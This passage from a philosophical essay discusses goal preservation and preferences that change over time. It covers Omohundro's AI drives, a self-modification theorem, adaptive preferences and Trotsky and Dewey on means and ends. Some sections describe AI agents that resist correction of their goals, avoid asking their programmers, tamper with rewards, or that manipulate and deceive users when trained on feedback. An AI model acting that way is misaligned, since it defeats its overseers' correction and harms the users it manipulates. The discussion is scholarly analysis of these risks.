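Suppose she has 40 years of work ahead of her and the values of 10, 6 and 2 now apply to each year. Each year at the bank brings a 10 per cent chance that her goal will change permanently. If it does, she will stay there and keep her salary from that year on. A single year at the bank looks attractive because its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, compared with 6 at the charity, so she might plan to go for one year and then return.

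But there is a 10 per cent chance that she won't want to return, and each of her remaining 39 years would then score 2 instead of 6. Her plan scores 9.2 + 0.9 × 39 × 6 + 0.1 × 39 × 2 = 227.6, while staying at the charity for 40 years scores 240. Even one year at the bank would be worthwhile only if that chance were below about 2.4 per cent, so she would need a very reliable way to protect her goal before accepting the job.

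## Would a perfect maximiser keep its own goals from changing?

Lena can't inspect her motives or stop them from changing before she starts at the bank. A computer program that could read and rewrite its own code might be able to do both, so much of the formal work on goal preservation (acting so that one's future self keeps one's present goals) is about artificial agents. In this work, the agent is usually a perfect maximiser of expected utility that can change its own goals.

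### Why present goals advise against change

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will bring more utility than leaving the code alone. It can even change its utility function if it proves that the new function is better according to the old one. Few changes of goal would pass this test, because the rewritten program would pursue something else, and its results would count under the old function only so far as they happened to serve the old goal.

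*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) predicts that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, perhaps at an arsonist's suggestion, and then works against its original goal. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to prevent the change, even if it didn't think its present goals were correct or value them for their own sake. A future self that shares those goals will do more to achieve them than one that doesn't.

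A reply to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a standard illustration. Someone offers Gandhi, who values non-violence above everything, a pill that would turn him into a homicidal maniac. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die, and he would kill them if he took it. He would be pleased with the killings afterwards, but that later satisfaction doesn't matter to him now.

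The argument tells Gandhi to count the killings as a cost, not to refuse the pill at any price. Suppose he wants as few people as possible to die by violence. The pill would lead him to kill five people before the police caught him, but a kidnapper will spare 50 hostages if he swallows it. His peaceful goal then recommends taking the pill. (If his goal were never to kill anyone himself, it would still tell him to refuse.)

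### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises Omohundro's argument. In its model, an agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far. One part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the agent's next policy or its next utility function, which in turn determines a policy. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a modification, because a single policy can specify how to respond to new experience.

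The agent values an action by a formula of this form:

Q(action) = expected value of [u(history so far) + γ × V(history so far)]

Here u scores the history up to and including the agent's next observation, V is the value of what follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later utility. An agent that can modify itself also has to settle which utility function u is, and which policy will choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

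- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions even if it has just selected a different one.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts what its new policy would actually do.

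Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. In a two-step version with invented numbers, the program first either keeps its goal, which scores a win as 1 and anything else as 0, or replaces it. It then plays a single game. It has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it kept its goal, and a 10 per cent chance if it replaced it, since every result then scores the same and it moves at random.

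| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic program replaces its goal, because its new utility function will give even a defeat the maximum score. The ignorant program expects to play equally well either way, so it is indifferent and may replace its goal by accident. Only the realistic program has a reason to keep its goal, because it expects to play badly without it and counts that against the change.

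People can reason in the same three ways. Aneri would be hedonistic in this sense if she joined the police because she would prefer police work once trained. A naive Lena resembles the ignorant agent because she plans as though she will still want to give her salary away. A sophisticated Lena who judges the future by her present goals is a realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues therefore support Omohundro's conclusion only for agents that predict how they will change and judge the result by their present goals.

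### What the theorem proves

Theorem 16 in the paper concerns a realistic agent whose initial policy is the best available by its original utility function. The theorem assumes that modifications don't in themselves raise or lower utility under this function, and that the agent's beliefs about what it will observe don't depend on its modifications. Under these assumptions, whatever the agent observes, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that score as well by the original function as those its first policy would have chosen.

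The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose the agent considers adopting a policy that would act worse, by the original function, after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, adopting this policy has a lower expected value than taking the same action in the world and keeping its current policy. An agent that chooses optimally will therefore not adopt it. Its next policy will also choose optimally, so the same argument applies at the following step.

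The theorem still allows harmless changes. A chess program might rewrite its code to find the same moves faster. It might also adopt a policy that would play terribly after an opening it never uses, since the theorem covers only situations that the agent's own actions lead to. Bill Hibbard had previously proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The same is true of ignorant agents, so his result offers little protection. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

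Their model also makes goals unusually easy to protect, because the agent chooses what to do and what to want separately. It can keep its goals whichever action it takes. Aneri and Lena can't, because the jobs themselves may change them. Suppose Lena has only two working years left, and each year at the bank still carries a 10 per cent risk of permanently changing her goal. Spending one year at the bank and then returning to the charity scores 9.2 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 14.8, compared with 12 for staying at the charity. If she were a perfect maximiser of her present goals, she would take the risk, though she would not if she had 40 years left.

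The agent in the model also knows which of its actions will modify it, an assumption that Everitt and colleagues say future work should relax. Ullmann-Margalit's drifter takes a temporary post without realising that he is starting a career. He may want to keep his goals as much as anyone, but he doesn't see what is changing them.

### When other people react to what you want

The model assumes that observations don't depend on modifications, so nobody in it can respond to the agent's goals. People often do respond to one another's goals, and MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, argues that it can therefore be rational, by your present preferences, to acquire different ones. In one of his examples, you have no marbles and want as many of MacIntosh's as possible. He is tired of guarding them, so he offers you five if you come to want exactly five, since you would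 then stop trying to take the rest. If you keep your present preference, you will get nothing, so by that preference you should give it up.

Another of his cases is almost the reverse of Gandhi's pill. A ruler with Christ's values wants as little harm as possible, and an enemy will attack unless it expects him to retaliate. Retaliation would add to the harm, so the enemy doesn't expect it. He could prevent the attack by acquiring the values of Dr Strangelove, whom MacIntosh describes as loving violence on provocation. Suppose an attack would kill 100 people and retaliation would kill another 100. If a peaceful ruler is certain to be attacked and a vengeful one has a 5 per cent chance of being attacked, becoming vengeful reduces the expected deaths from 100 to 0.05 × 200 = 10.

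This works only if the enemy can tell that the ruler has changed. If the enemy still thought him peaceful and attacked, 200 people would die. Omohundro, who credits the point to Carl Shulman, likewise lists commitments to retaliate as an exception to goal preservation, and says that the agent must reveal its new utility function to the other side. The ruler may also be unable to change back. Once he values revenge, he may protect that value for the same reasons that Gandhi refuses the pill.

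Häggström (2020) introduces a paper he wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy on how such pressures could affect an advanced AI. They suggest that it might modify its utility function to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail more effectively. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions the more benign case of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which could make it easier to deal with.

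In MacIntosh's most difficult variation, you get the five marbles only if you come to hate marbles. He still thinks you should change. You will wish you had no marbles by the time they arrive, but your present preference is for having them, not for enjoying them. He compares this to buying life insurance for a family you won't be alive to see benefit. The comparison is persuasive for preferences about how things turn out. But most people who want marbles probably want to have them while they still like them, which gives them no reason to accept the offer.

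MacIntosh also rejects the idea that people must always take their foreseen preferences into account. Suppose he prefers films to a house now but will prefer a house later. He says that using both preferences would mean choosing as though he preferred each to the other. Pettigrew's weighted averages avoid this contradiction because they combine the two rankings into one consistent ranking. MacIntosh can still ask why his present self should give the later ranking any weight.

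MacIntosh thinks the ruler could still be the same person after adopting Strangelove's values, because he would have changed by reasoning from his original values, whereas chemical brainwashing might have replaced him with somebody else. A ruler who only wants to prevent harm doesn't need to settle this, since his plan works just as well if somebody else deters the attack.

MacIntosh and Omohundro both use an agent's present goals to judge whether it should change them. They reach different answers because they imagine different situations, and an agent that nobody is watching has much less reason to change its goals than one whose rivals can read its intentions.

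### Goals that the agent is still learning

Judging changes by present goals can also work badly when the agent isn't sure those goals are the right ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers let the utility function change as the agent learns what they want, the agent will have a reason to stop learning.

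*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a machine that thinks it equally likely that its purpose is to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it can ask its programmer which purpose is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will learn the answer and then either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Its current values weight both purposes equally, so it values these outcomes at 0.5 and 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, which is less than 1.5, so the machine prefers not to ask.

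The mistake is to judge the machine's later actions as though it would still be uncertain. If it scored each outcome by what it would know at that point, asking would have an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask. This differs from the chess program's hedonism because the machine's goal, both before and after asking, is to do whatever is right, and asking changes only its estimate of what that is.

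But suppose the machine already knows that the programmer will answer "cake", and its values will stay half-and-half unless it hears this. Asking is now worth 1 and staying ignorant is worth 1.5, so it avoids the question again. Armstrong's solution is to require that the machine's present confidence in each purpose match the confidence it expects to have later, as Effie's did when she was thinking of joining the army. A machine that expected to hear "cake" would then already believe it, and would gain nothing by not asking. (To rule out some subtler tricks, the same must hold given any particular fact.)

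Armstrong also describes an agent that maximises one utility function until an approved change and a different one afterwards. The agent gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the change, so it doesn't protect its goals, even though it maximises utility at every stage. A perfect maximiser therefore preserves its goals only if it counts pursuing different goals later as a loss.

### When the picture of the world changes

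An agent may also learn that the world isn't as its goals assume, which programmers call an ontological crisis. In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, William Gillis (2016) thinks that humans survive such crises because they don't have a single, uniform utility function. A person weighs things differently when fetching coffee in the morning than when walking around in the evening, and also absorbs parts of other people's outlooks. In his account, many slightly different versions of a person therefore face a disturbing discovery. Some cope better than others, and the versions gradually merge again.

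The way people survive an ontological crisis also allows their values to drift. Gillis argues that if this is the only way to survive one, any mind capable of original science must be open to value drift. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips could then never become dangerous while keeping that goal, because becoming dangerous would require scientific discoveries that would unsettle the goal.

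Gillis gives a plausible account of how people cope, but doesn't show that there is no other way. An agent could try to translate its goal into the new picture of the world. If U is its old utility function and *f* matches each outcome in the new picture with one in the old, it can use

U′(x) = U(f(x))

A collector who wants gold, and identifies it by its colour and weight, can learn chemistry and keep collecting the same metal, now identifying it more accurately. He will have to throw away some fool's gold, which he collected only because he mistook it for gold.

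Sometimes there is more than one reasonable translation. Suppose a clockmaker wants two clocks in distant cities to strike at the same instant, and then learns from the theory of relativity that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether the strikes are simultaneous. She could make them simultaneous for someone standing on the Earth or for someone passing in a spacecraft. Her old goal doesn't determine which, because she had assumed that the two would always agree. She needs some further reason to choose, and that choice may be a small change in what she wants. But she would do almost the same thing in her workshop under either translation.

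Translating a goal into a new picture of the world can also fail altogether. If a woman's only goal is to obey God and she stops believing in God, nothing she now believes in would count as achieving it. Cases like this show that some discoveries can leave an agent unable to keep its goal, but not that every goal must eventually change. A goal about paperclips looks fairly safe, since simple objects are easy to recognise under very different theories of the world. A medieval blacksmith and a modern physicist, for example, would mostly agree about which objects on a table were nails.

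Everitt and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining utility over the agent's actions and observations. Their chess program pursues a number it receives as a reward, and it can keep doing so whatever it learns about physics. They acknowledge, though, that their theorem doesn't rule out the program tampering with the chess software to get the reward without winning. Omohundro recommended stating goals in terms of what should happen in the world, which would remove the incentive to tamper. But such a goal depends on a model of the world that may be wrong.

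### Why expect fixed goals at all?

The goal-preservation argument assumes an agent that already has a definite goal. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist grants that such an agent would protect its goal, but asks why an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI as capable as a person across many kinds of task, would be built that way. Humans can reason and plan in almost any area of life without a single fixed goal, and they often welcome changes in what they want.

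One reply is that unstable goals tend to become stable, because agents with stable goals get more done. Another compares a changing agent to Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. If Alice and the werewolf keep undoing each other's work, both may do better by agreeing to become a single agent with compromise goals.

In the example, both Alices have a reason to want stable goals, though each would prefer her own goals to last. Human Alice can act on that reason because the full moon is predictable and the change is obvious. Someone whose values shift slightly every year may never notice that there is a future self to restrain. The compromise would also need a common scale for the two Alices' utilities, which is as hard to find for them as it is for Aneri's present and future selves.

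Other replies question whether a capable agent needs a single goal. One suggests that learning systems have a range of values that depend on the situation, and may add new ones when the old ones give poor guidance. For example, someone brought up not to steal or kill may find that these rules don't help her choose a charity. On the basis of her older values, she might adopt utilitarianism for that purpose but restrict it wherever it conflicts with them.

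According to a later comment on the post, any general pull towards a fixed goal is probably tiny compared with the influence of an AI system's training. Omohundro's argument can't settle this dispute because it concerns what an agent with a definite goal would do, not how agents acquire their goals.

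## What should a utilitarian do when an action changes what other people want?

Gandhi can refuse a pill that would change his values, but people often have no say in how someone else's decision will change what they want. A parent who pays for piano lessons affects both what the child gets now and what the child will want later. This is awkward for preference utilitarians because, unlike hedonists and objective list theorists, they judge outcomes by what people want.

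Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that there are two ways to satisfy a preference. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, someone can give her an apple or get her to prefer bananas. Either way, she ends up with what she wants, and preference utilitarianism alone gives no reason to favour one method over the other. That seems harmless with fruit, but it would be wrong to respond to a starving man by making him want to die.

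### Counting only changes to the world

Zinke uses two cases to argue against the obvious repair, which is to hold people's present preferences fixed and give credit only for changing the world to fit them. In the first, Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents can't satisfy her wish, so they would do better to interest her in painting or sport. In the second, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains, while Ben wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and won't go separately, so they can't both be satisfied unless one of them changes preference.

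Judging acts by people's present preferences also gives odd results when an act changes both the world and those preferences. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents want to keep a car park and 40 would rather have a garden there. If the council made the garden, 30 of the car park's supporters would come to prefer it. Under this rule, the council should keep the car park, because present preferences favour it by 60 to 40. But if an earlier council had made the garden, 70 people would prefer it, and the same rule would forbid bringing back the car park. The rule favours whatever the town already has, so it can't show which arrangement is better.

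The council could instead count the preferences people would have under each arrangement. The garden would then win, because it would satisfy 70 people and the car park only 60. But the garden's total would be the same whether the 30 people who changed their minds had discovered that they liked sitting on the grass or had believed a dishonest publicity campaign.

Zinke applies this second way of counting to an extreme case, a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Plugging everyone in would satisfy as many preferences as possible without improving anything else.

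Most people would object that they have a strong preference against anyone tampering with their preferences. Zinke replies that the machine could remove that preference first. This reply works only if a preference stops counting once the person no longer has it, and someone who thinks we should respect the wishes of the dead will deny that it does.

Zinke considers a compromise on which we satisfy people's existing preferences where possible and change them only when they can't be satisfied. This gives sensible advice about Ann and forbids the machine. However, the best reason for giving existing preferences priority seems to be respect for autonomy, which has no obvious place in a theory on which only satisfied preferences matter. The compromise is also open to abuse, because the person who changes a preference may be the one who made it impossible to satisfy. An employer who refuses to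 promote women could use the compromise to justify teaching them not to want promotion.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available. If only satisfied preferences matter, there is nothing wrong with keeping the fox away from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. Elster objected that the fox is indifferent to the grapes only because he can't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Elster distinguished the fox, who doesn't notice that his preferences are changing, from someone who deliberately trains himself to want less, as the Stoics did.

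The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied this idea to severe deprivation. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, although widows were an especially deprived group. This is striking evidence that people's own reports can hide hardship, but weaker evidence about preferences, because the widows may have wanted better health as much as anyone and had a lower standard for calling themselves well.

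Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for many years. The kiln never promoted women and paid them less than men, but she didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were.

Adaptive preferences can also direct help away from the people who need it most. Suppose a charity can build a clinic in one of two equally unhealthy villages, each with 200 people. In the first, which had a clinic until recently, 150 people want one. In the second, which has never had one, only 50 do. Counting preferences favours the first village, because people in the second have gone without a clinic for so long that fewer of them want one.

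### Which preferences should count?

One remedy is to count only informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned well. This helps when people have adapted out of ignorance. Jayamma might want equal pay as soon as she heard that other kilns offered it. But information doesn't always revive a lost desire, and a well-informed villager may still not care about her health. It also doesn't remove every preference that a person would be better off without. Ann could know how bad her voice is and still want only to be a pop star.

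Another remedy, closer to Elster's own view, is to count only preferences formed autonomously. This excludes the fox's preference and allows the Stoic's. But nobody chooses most of the influences on what they want. A woman who took her religion from her parents may be as devoted to it as any convert, and it would be insulting to ignore her wishes because of where they came from. A utilitarian who discounts a preference also has to work out what should replace it. If Jayamma's acceptance of her wages doesn't count, the utilitarian still has to find out how much she would have cared about equal pay compared with, say, shorter hours.

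Nussbaum relies on objective goods. She lists central human capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment, and argues that governments should guarantee everyone a minimum level of each. On this view, a villager without medical care lacks something important whether or not she minds. Critics usually object that whoever writes the list can overrule people who know what they want. Nussbaum replies that governments should provide opportunities and let people decline them, so that a nun with enough food may still fast. This is a good answer in the nun's case, but providing opportunities costs money. If the villagers would rather have a temple than a clinic, somebody still has to decide whether to follow the list or the villagers' preferences. A utilitarian who follows the list has given up the idea that only preferences matter.

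### When every step is an improvement

Economists who judge an economy by consumers' preferences have a similar problem. Yaari (1977), in *Endogenous changes in tastes*, drew on economic models of changing tastes and on the philosophical debate about paternalism, including Mill's *On Liberty*. If markets produce some of the wants they satisfy, as J. K. Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society*, then customers' satisfaction is weaker evidence that a market serves them well. But an official who wants to overrule those customers needs other evidence that he knows better.

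Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares the problem to using a measuring rod whose length changes with the table it is measuring. He thinks such a rod could still be useful if we knew how it changed. Suppose a person prefers whichever of A and B she is used to, so she would never agree to switch directly. She may still be able to get from A to B in smaller steps, preferring each one when she takes it, but be unable to get back to A that way. Von Weizsäcker suggests that B is then, in a certain sense, better than A.

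Here is an example with invented numbers. A woman's taste for playing the piano depends on how much she is used to practising.

| What she is used to | Value of no practice | Value of 1 hour a week | Value of 3 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 hour a week | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 hours a week | 1 | 7 | 12 |

If she has never played, she would agree to practise for one hour a week but not three. Once she is used to one hour, she would rather do three. After that she won't want to cut back, so three hours ranks highest.

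This method fails if a chain of improvements can lead back to its start. The simplest way for that to happen is for people always to prefer what they aren't used to. Von Weizsäcker rules this out with a condition he calls preference conservatism: if someone used to *x* prefers *y*, she must still prefer *y* to *x* when she is used to *y*. (He also calls such preferences adaptive, but his condition is different from Elster's and covers preferences that never change.)

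Conservatism doesn't rule out every circle. Von Weizsäcker shows this with a case in which a woman can live in the city, the suburbs or the country.

| Where she is used to living | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| City | Suburbs, city, country |
| Suburbs | Country, suburbs, city |
| Country | City, country, suburbs |

She moves from the city to the suburbs, then to the country, and then back to the city. She never regrets a move once she has settled in, so her preferences meet the condition. But if each move costs £5,000, she ends up back in the city with £15,000 less. An economist who treated each move as progress would have to rank the suburbs above the city, the country above the suburbs and the city above the country.

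Von Weizsäcker adds three assumptions to exclude such circles. The first is that preferences are continuous, so that tiny changes don't reverse them. The second is that people always prefer a basket with more of every good. The third restricts how a person's old and new trade-offs between goods can differ. He proves that, given these assumptions and conservatism, no chain of improvements can return to its start. He also proves a rough converse, that if no chain is circular, a single fixed ranking shows which baskets a person can reach from which others.

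The full proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for people who value each option most when they are used to it. The piano player is like this. When she begins, doing no practice is worth 5 to her and one hour is worth 6. One hour rises to 8 as she gets used to it, and three hours is then worth 9, rising to 12. In general,

U(x₀ when used to x₀) < U(x₁ when used to x₀) ≤ U(x₁ when used to x₁) < U(x₂ when used to x₁) ≤ …

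Each step is an improvement, and getting used to a situation never lowers its value. The value of her current situation therefore keeps rising, so she can't return to one that was worth less. No such set of utilities fits the woman who keeps moving house.

The theorem's assumptions suit goods that people can buy in slightly larger or smaller amounts. Homes and careers are different, because nobody can move from conservation to police work in small steps. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a series of career changes, each of which looks like an improvement, will be an improvement overall.

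Even when a chain isn't circular, its last step may not be the best. Albert and Hahnel report in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* that the economist Robert Pollak made this objection to an earlier version of the theory. A non-smoker who would refuse to smoke three packs of cigarettes a day might agree to half a pack. Once used to that, he might want a whole pack, and eventually three. Pollak thought this showed only that the smoker didn't understand how habits form. The objection is serious because the numbers in the piano table would fit the smoker equally well. Both people move willingly towards a habit they would once have refused, so something other than those numbers has to explain why only the pianist is better off.

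Von Weizsäcker's answer assumes that people prefer a series of improvements to staying as they are, even when they know their preferences will change along the way. He calls this the Improvement Axiom. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Vanberg finds it plausible for practising the piano but much less so for alcohol and tobacco. He also warns that ranking options this way could justify coercion. If three hours of practice is better than none, a government might skip the intermediate steps and force people to practise. Von Weizsäcker wants to protect people's freedom to choose, but Vanberg points out that someone who values freedom for its own sake doesn't need a single correct ranking of the options.

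Von Weizsäcker also uses the theory to defend markets. Voters who are used to the status quo tend to reject change, whereas an entrepreneur can launch a product that most people would have voted against but later come to like. This does happen, but a tobacco company could make the same defence of cigarettes.

### Do institutions shape what people want?

Albert and Hahnel think that economists have paid too little attention to how economic institutions affect people's wants. In their 1990 book, they argue that every kind of work or consumption both satisfies a person's present preferences to some degree and changes her character, and so her later preferences. They conclude that a model that takes preferences as given will give the wrong value for an activity, much as a model of education would if it ignored the effect on later earnings. They also prove that rational people who foresee these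 changes will generally develop a taste for things they expect to be cheap and lose their taste for things they expect to be expensive. What people want may therefore closely match what an economy supplies only because they have adjusted to it.

Albert and Hahnel prove that even when people's tastes adjust to prices, a competitive equilibrium is still Pareto optimal if people have perfect foresight and the market has no other faults. Pareto optimal means that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Problems arise when a price is wrong for some other reason, because people then adjust their tastes to it.

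Suppose it costs society £20 to provide a seat at a concert, but the only hall in town charges £30. A music lover would go to 10 concerts a year at £20 but goes to 8 at £30. Because she expects the high price to last, she also takes fewer music lessons, and so enjoys concerts less the following year. That year, she would go to 8 at £20 but goes to 6 at £30. An economist who takes her current tastes as given will say in both years that the high price makes her miss two concerts. In the second year it actually makes her miss four, because at £20 she would have kept up her lessons and would still go to 10. Albert and Hahnel prove that, in their model, a gap of this kind grows over time.

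The mechanism is believable, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. People in the model live forever and know exactly how each activity will change them. The students in the gym experiment, however, failed to predict how going would affect them. The growing gap may not depend on this foresight, since someone who goes to fewer concerts could lose interest without planning to. Albert and Hahnel acknowledge that status can have the opposite effect, because some people want things more when they are expensive.

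Their result about faultless markets also assumes there are no external effects, so one person's consumption can't directly affect another's well-being. This leaves out much of how institutions shape wants. Aneri, for example, expects to value conformity more, partly because her fellow officers value it.

Albert and Hahnel also assume that we should score a life by adding up how satisfied the person is in each period, judged by the preferences she has in that period. This rule implies that Aneri should join the police. Someone who thinks that her present values should count for more could accept every step of their proofs and still disagree about which economy is best.

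### Systems that influence the people they serve

The same choice of standard arises for designers of software that learns to satisfy its users. A video service trained to maximise clicks, for instance, may get more of them by changing what people like to watch. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend a standard model in which a system acts in a series of steps and receives a numerical reward for each. In their version, the reward depends on the user's state of mind, θ, and the system's actions can change θ. Most of the objectives they study add up

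R_θ(what happens at step 1) + R_θ(what happens at step 2) + …

and differ over which θ should do the scoring.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now scores being shown them at −100, but once converted he would score each further showing at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's state of mind at that step, showing him the theories three times totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which ranks above leaving him alone.

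In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate it if he did. Encouraging Derek therefore changes both the world and his preferences. If only his original preferences count, the assistant should turn him into a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

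Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | What it counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, by the user's preferences at that step | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | Every step, by the user's preferences at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Every step, by the user's preferences at the start | Makes Derek a miserable poet, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
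| Natural shifts reward | Every step, by the preferences the user would have had without the system | Still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | In most of the examples, allows the system to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by present preferences | Offers misleading headlines that gain clicks now and lose the user's trust later |
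| Privileged reward | Every step, by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Requires designers to decide which set is correct, and can still lead the user away from it |
| ParetoUD | Only policies at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the user could come to have | Often leaves inaction as the only option, as with Bob |

Several of these objectives correspond to proposals about people. Initial reward is the rule of counting only changes to the world, and privileged reward is what a utilitarian would use if she thought informed preferences were the correct ones. A single case is enough to show that an objective can fail, so the criticism holds even though the examples are very simple. The examples also assume that the designers know exactly what Bob and Derek would prefer in each state of mind, so better information wouldn't remove the problem.

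Carroll and colleagues also observe that the same numbers can describe either a harmful influence or a welcome one. If the system introduced Bob to exercise, which he dreaded and then came to love, changing his preferences might seem kind. Von Weizsäcker faces the same difficulty with the pianist and the smoker. A designer can't tell from the pattern of preferences alone whether a change is good.

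Later work has tested whether training produces this kind of influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were only 2 per cent of users, and behaved normally with the rest. Extra safety training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment is evidence about what such training rewards, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how much real people's preferences would change.

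A designer who doesn't want to judge which influences are good could choose ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight objectives. But some systems are useful mainly because they change people, as tutors and therapists do. A tutor who followed ParetoUD could not teach a pupil anything that would leave her worse off by even one set of preferences she might come to have.

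## Can means and ends be kept apart over long periods?

People who plan by consequences usually choose a goal and then look for the most effective way to reach it. This works only if the original goal still guides them near the end. A political movement may take decades to reach its goal, and along the way it can change what its members, its opponents and the public want. Revolutionaries have long argued about which methods make a movement likely to keep its original goal.

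### Trotsky and Dewey

By 1938 Stalin's purges had convinced many people that Marxists would do anything for the revolution. Leon Trotsky, whom Stalin had driven into exile, answered them in the pamphlet *Their Morals and Ours*. He agreed that a means can be justified only by its end, but added that the end needs justifying too. For a Marxist, he wrote, an end is justified if it leads to greater human power over nature and to the abolition of people's power over one another. He held that a means is permissible only if it really leads to the liberation of mankind.

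Trotsky thought this ruled out many methods, and he objected to them because of what they do to people. In a passage that the newspaper Workers Vanguard reprints, he rejects methods that set some workers against others, try to make the masses happy without their participation, or replace their faith in themselves with worship of leaders.

The American philosopher John Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means, and he too rejected appeals to conscience or eternal truths. But he thought Trotsky was using the word "end" for two different things: the result an action actually has, and the end-in-view, which is the idea of a result that guides someone while she acts. For example, a builder's idea of the finished house is an end-in-view that helps her decide what to do next, while the house she actually builds is the result.

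Dewey thought that "the end justifies the means" had earned its bad reputation because people justified their means by the end-in-view, the result they intended. Someone who sincerely aims at liberation may feel no need to check whether taking hostages brings it any closer. Trotsky seemed to promise such a check, but then wrote that revolutionary morality deduces its rules of conduct from the laws of social development, above all the class struggle. Dewey compared this to a physician who deduces the only route to health from a law of biology and so sees no reason to examine anything further. Even if class struggle were a law of history, that wouldn't show that the struggle leads to liberation or which of the many ways of conducting it to choose.

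New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* points out that Dewey's main complaint was about Trotsky's unjustified choice of class struggle, not his view of means and ends. The two men agreed on a lot. The Anarchist Library's *Our Morals and Theirs* quotes Trotsky as saying that the end and the means "constantly change places". Trotsky could also have replied that he had learned the importance of class struggle from earlier revolutions, which is the kind of evidence Dewey wanted. That reply works only if some result would have made him give up class struggle as a means, because otherwise he wasn't judging it by its consequences.

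Dewey argued more broadly in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people revise their ends as they try out the means. He borrowed a story from Charles Lamb in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then burn down a house whenever they want more. Dewey thought it was absurd to value the pork without considering what it took to get it. Ends-in-view (the results people aim for) also come from experience. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, a hungry newborn first cries with no aim, notices that crying brings food, and then starts to cry in order to be fed.

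The villagers should build an oven, but doing so need not change how much they like pork. They wanted to burn houses only because they knew no other way to roast it, so learning about ovens removes that preference. Dewey distrusted sharp distinctions between what people value as a means and what they value for itself, but the distinction is useful here. A movement whose members change its goal because they have learned what they must sacrifice for it differs from one whose members have stopped caring about the goal. Some means also leave the end unchanged, as scaffolding does when a builder uses it to put up a house. Dewey's claim is more plausible when the work takes years and the people doing it will have to live in the result.

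### The anarchist case for prefiguration

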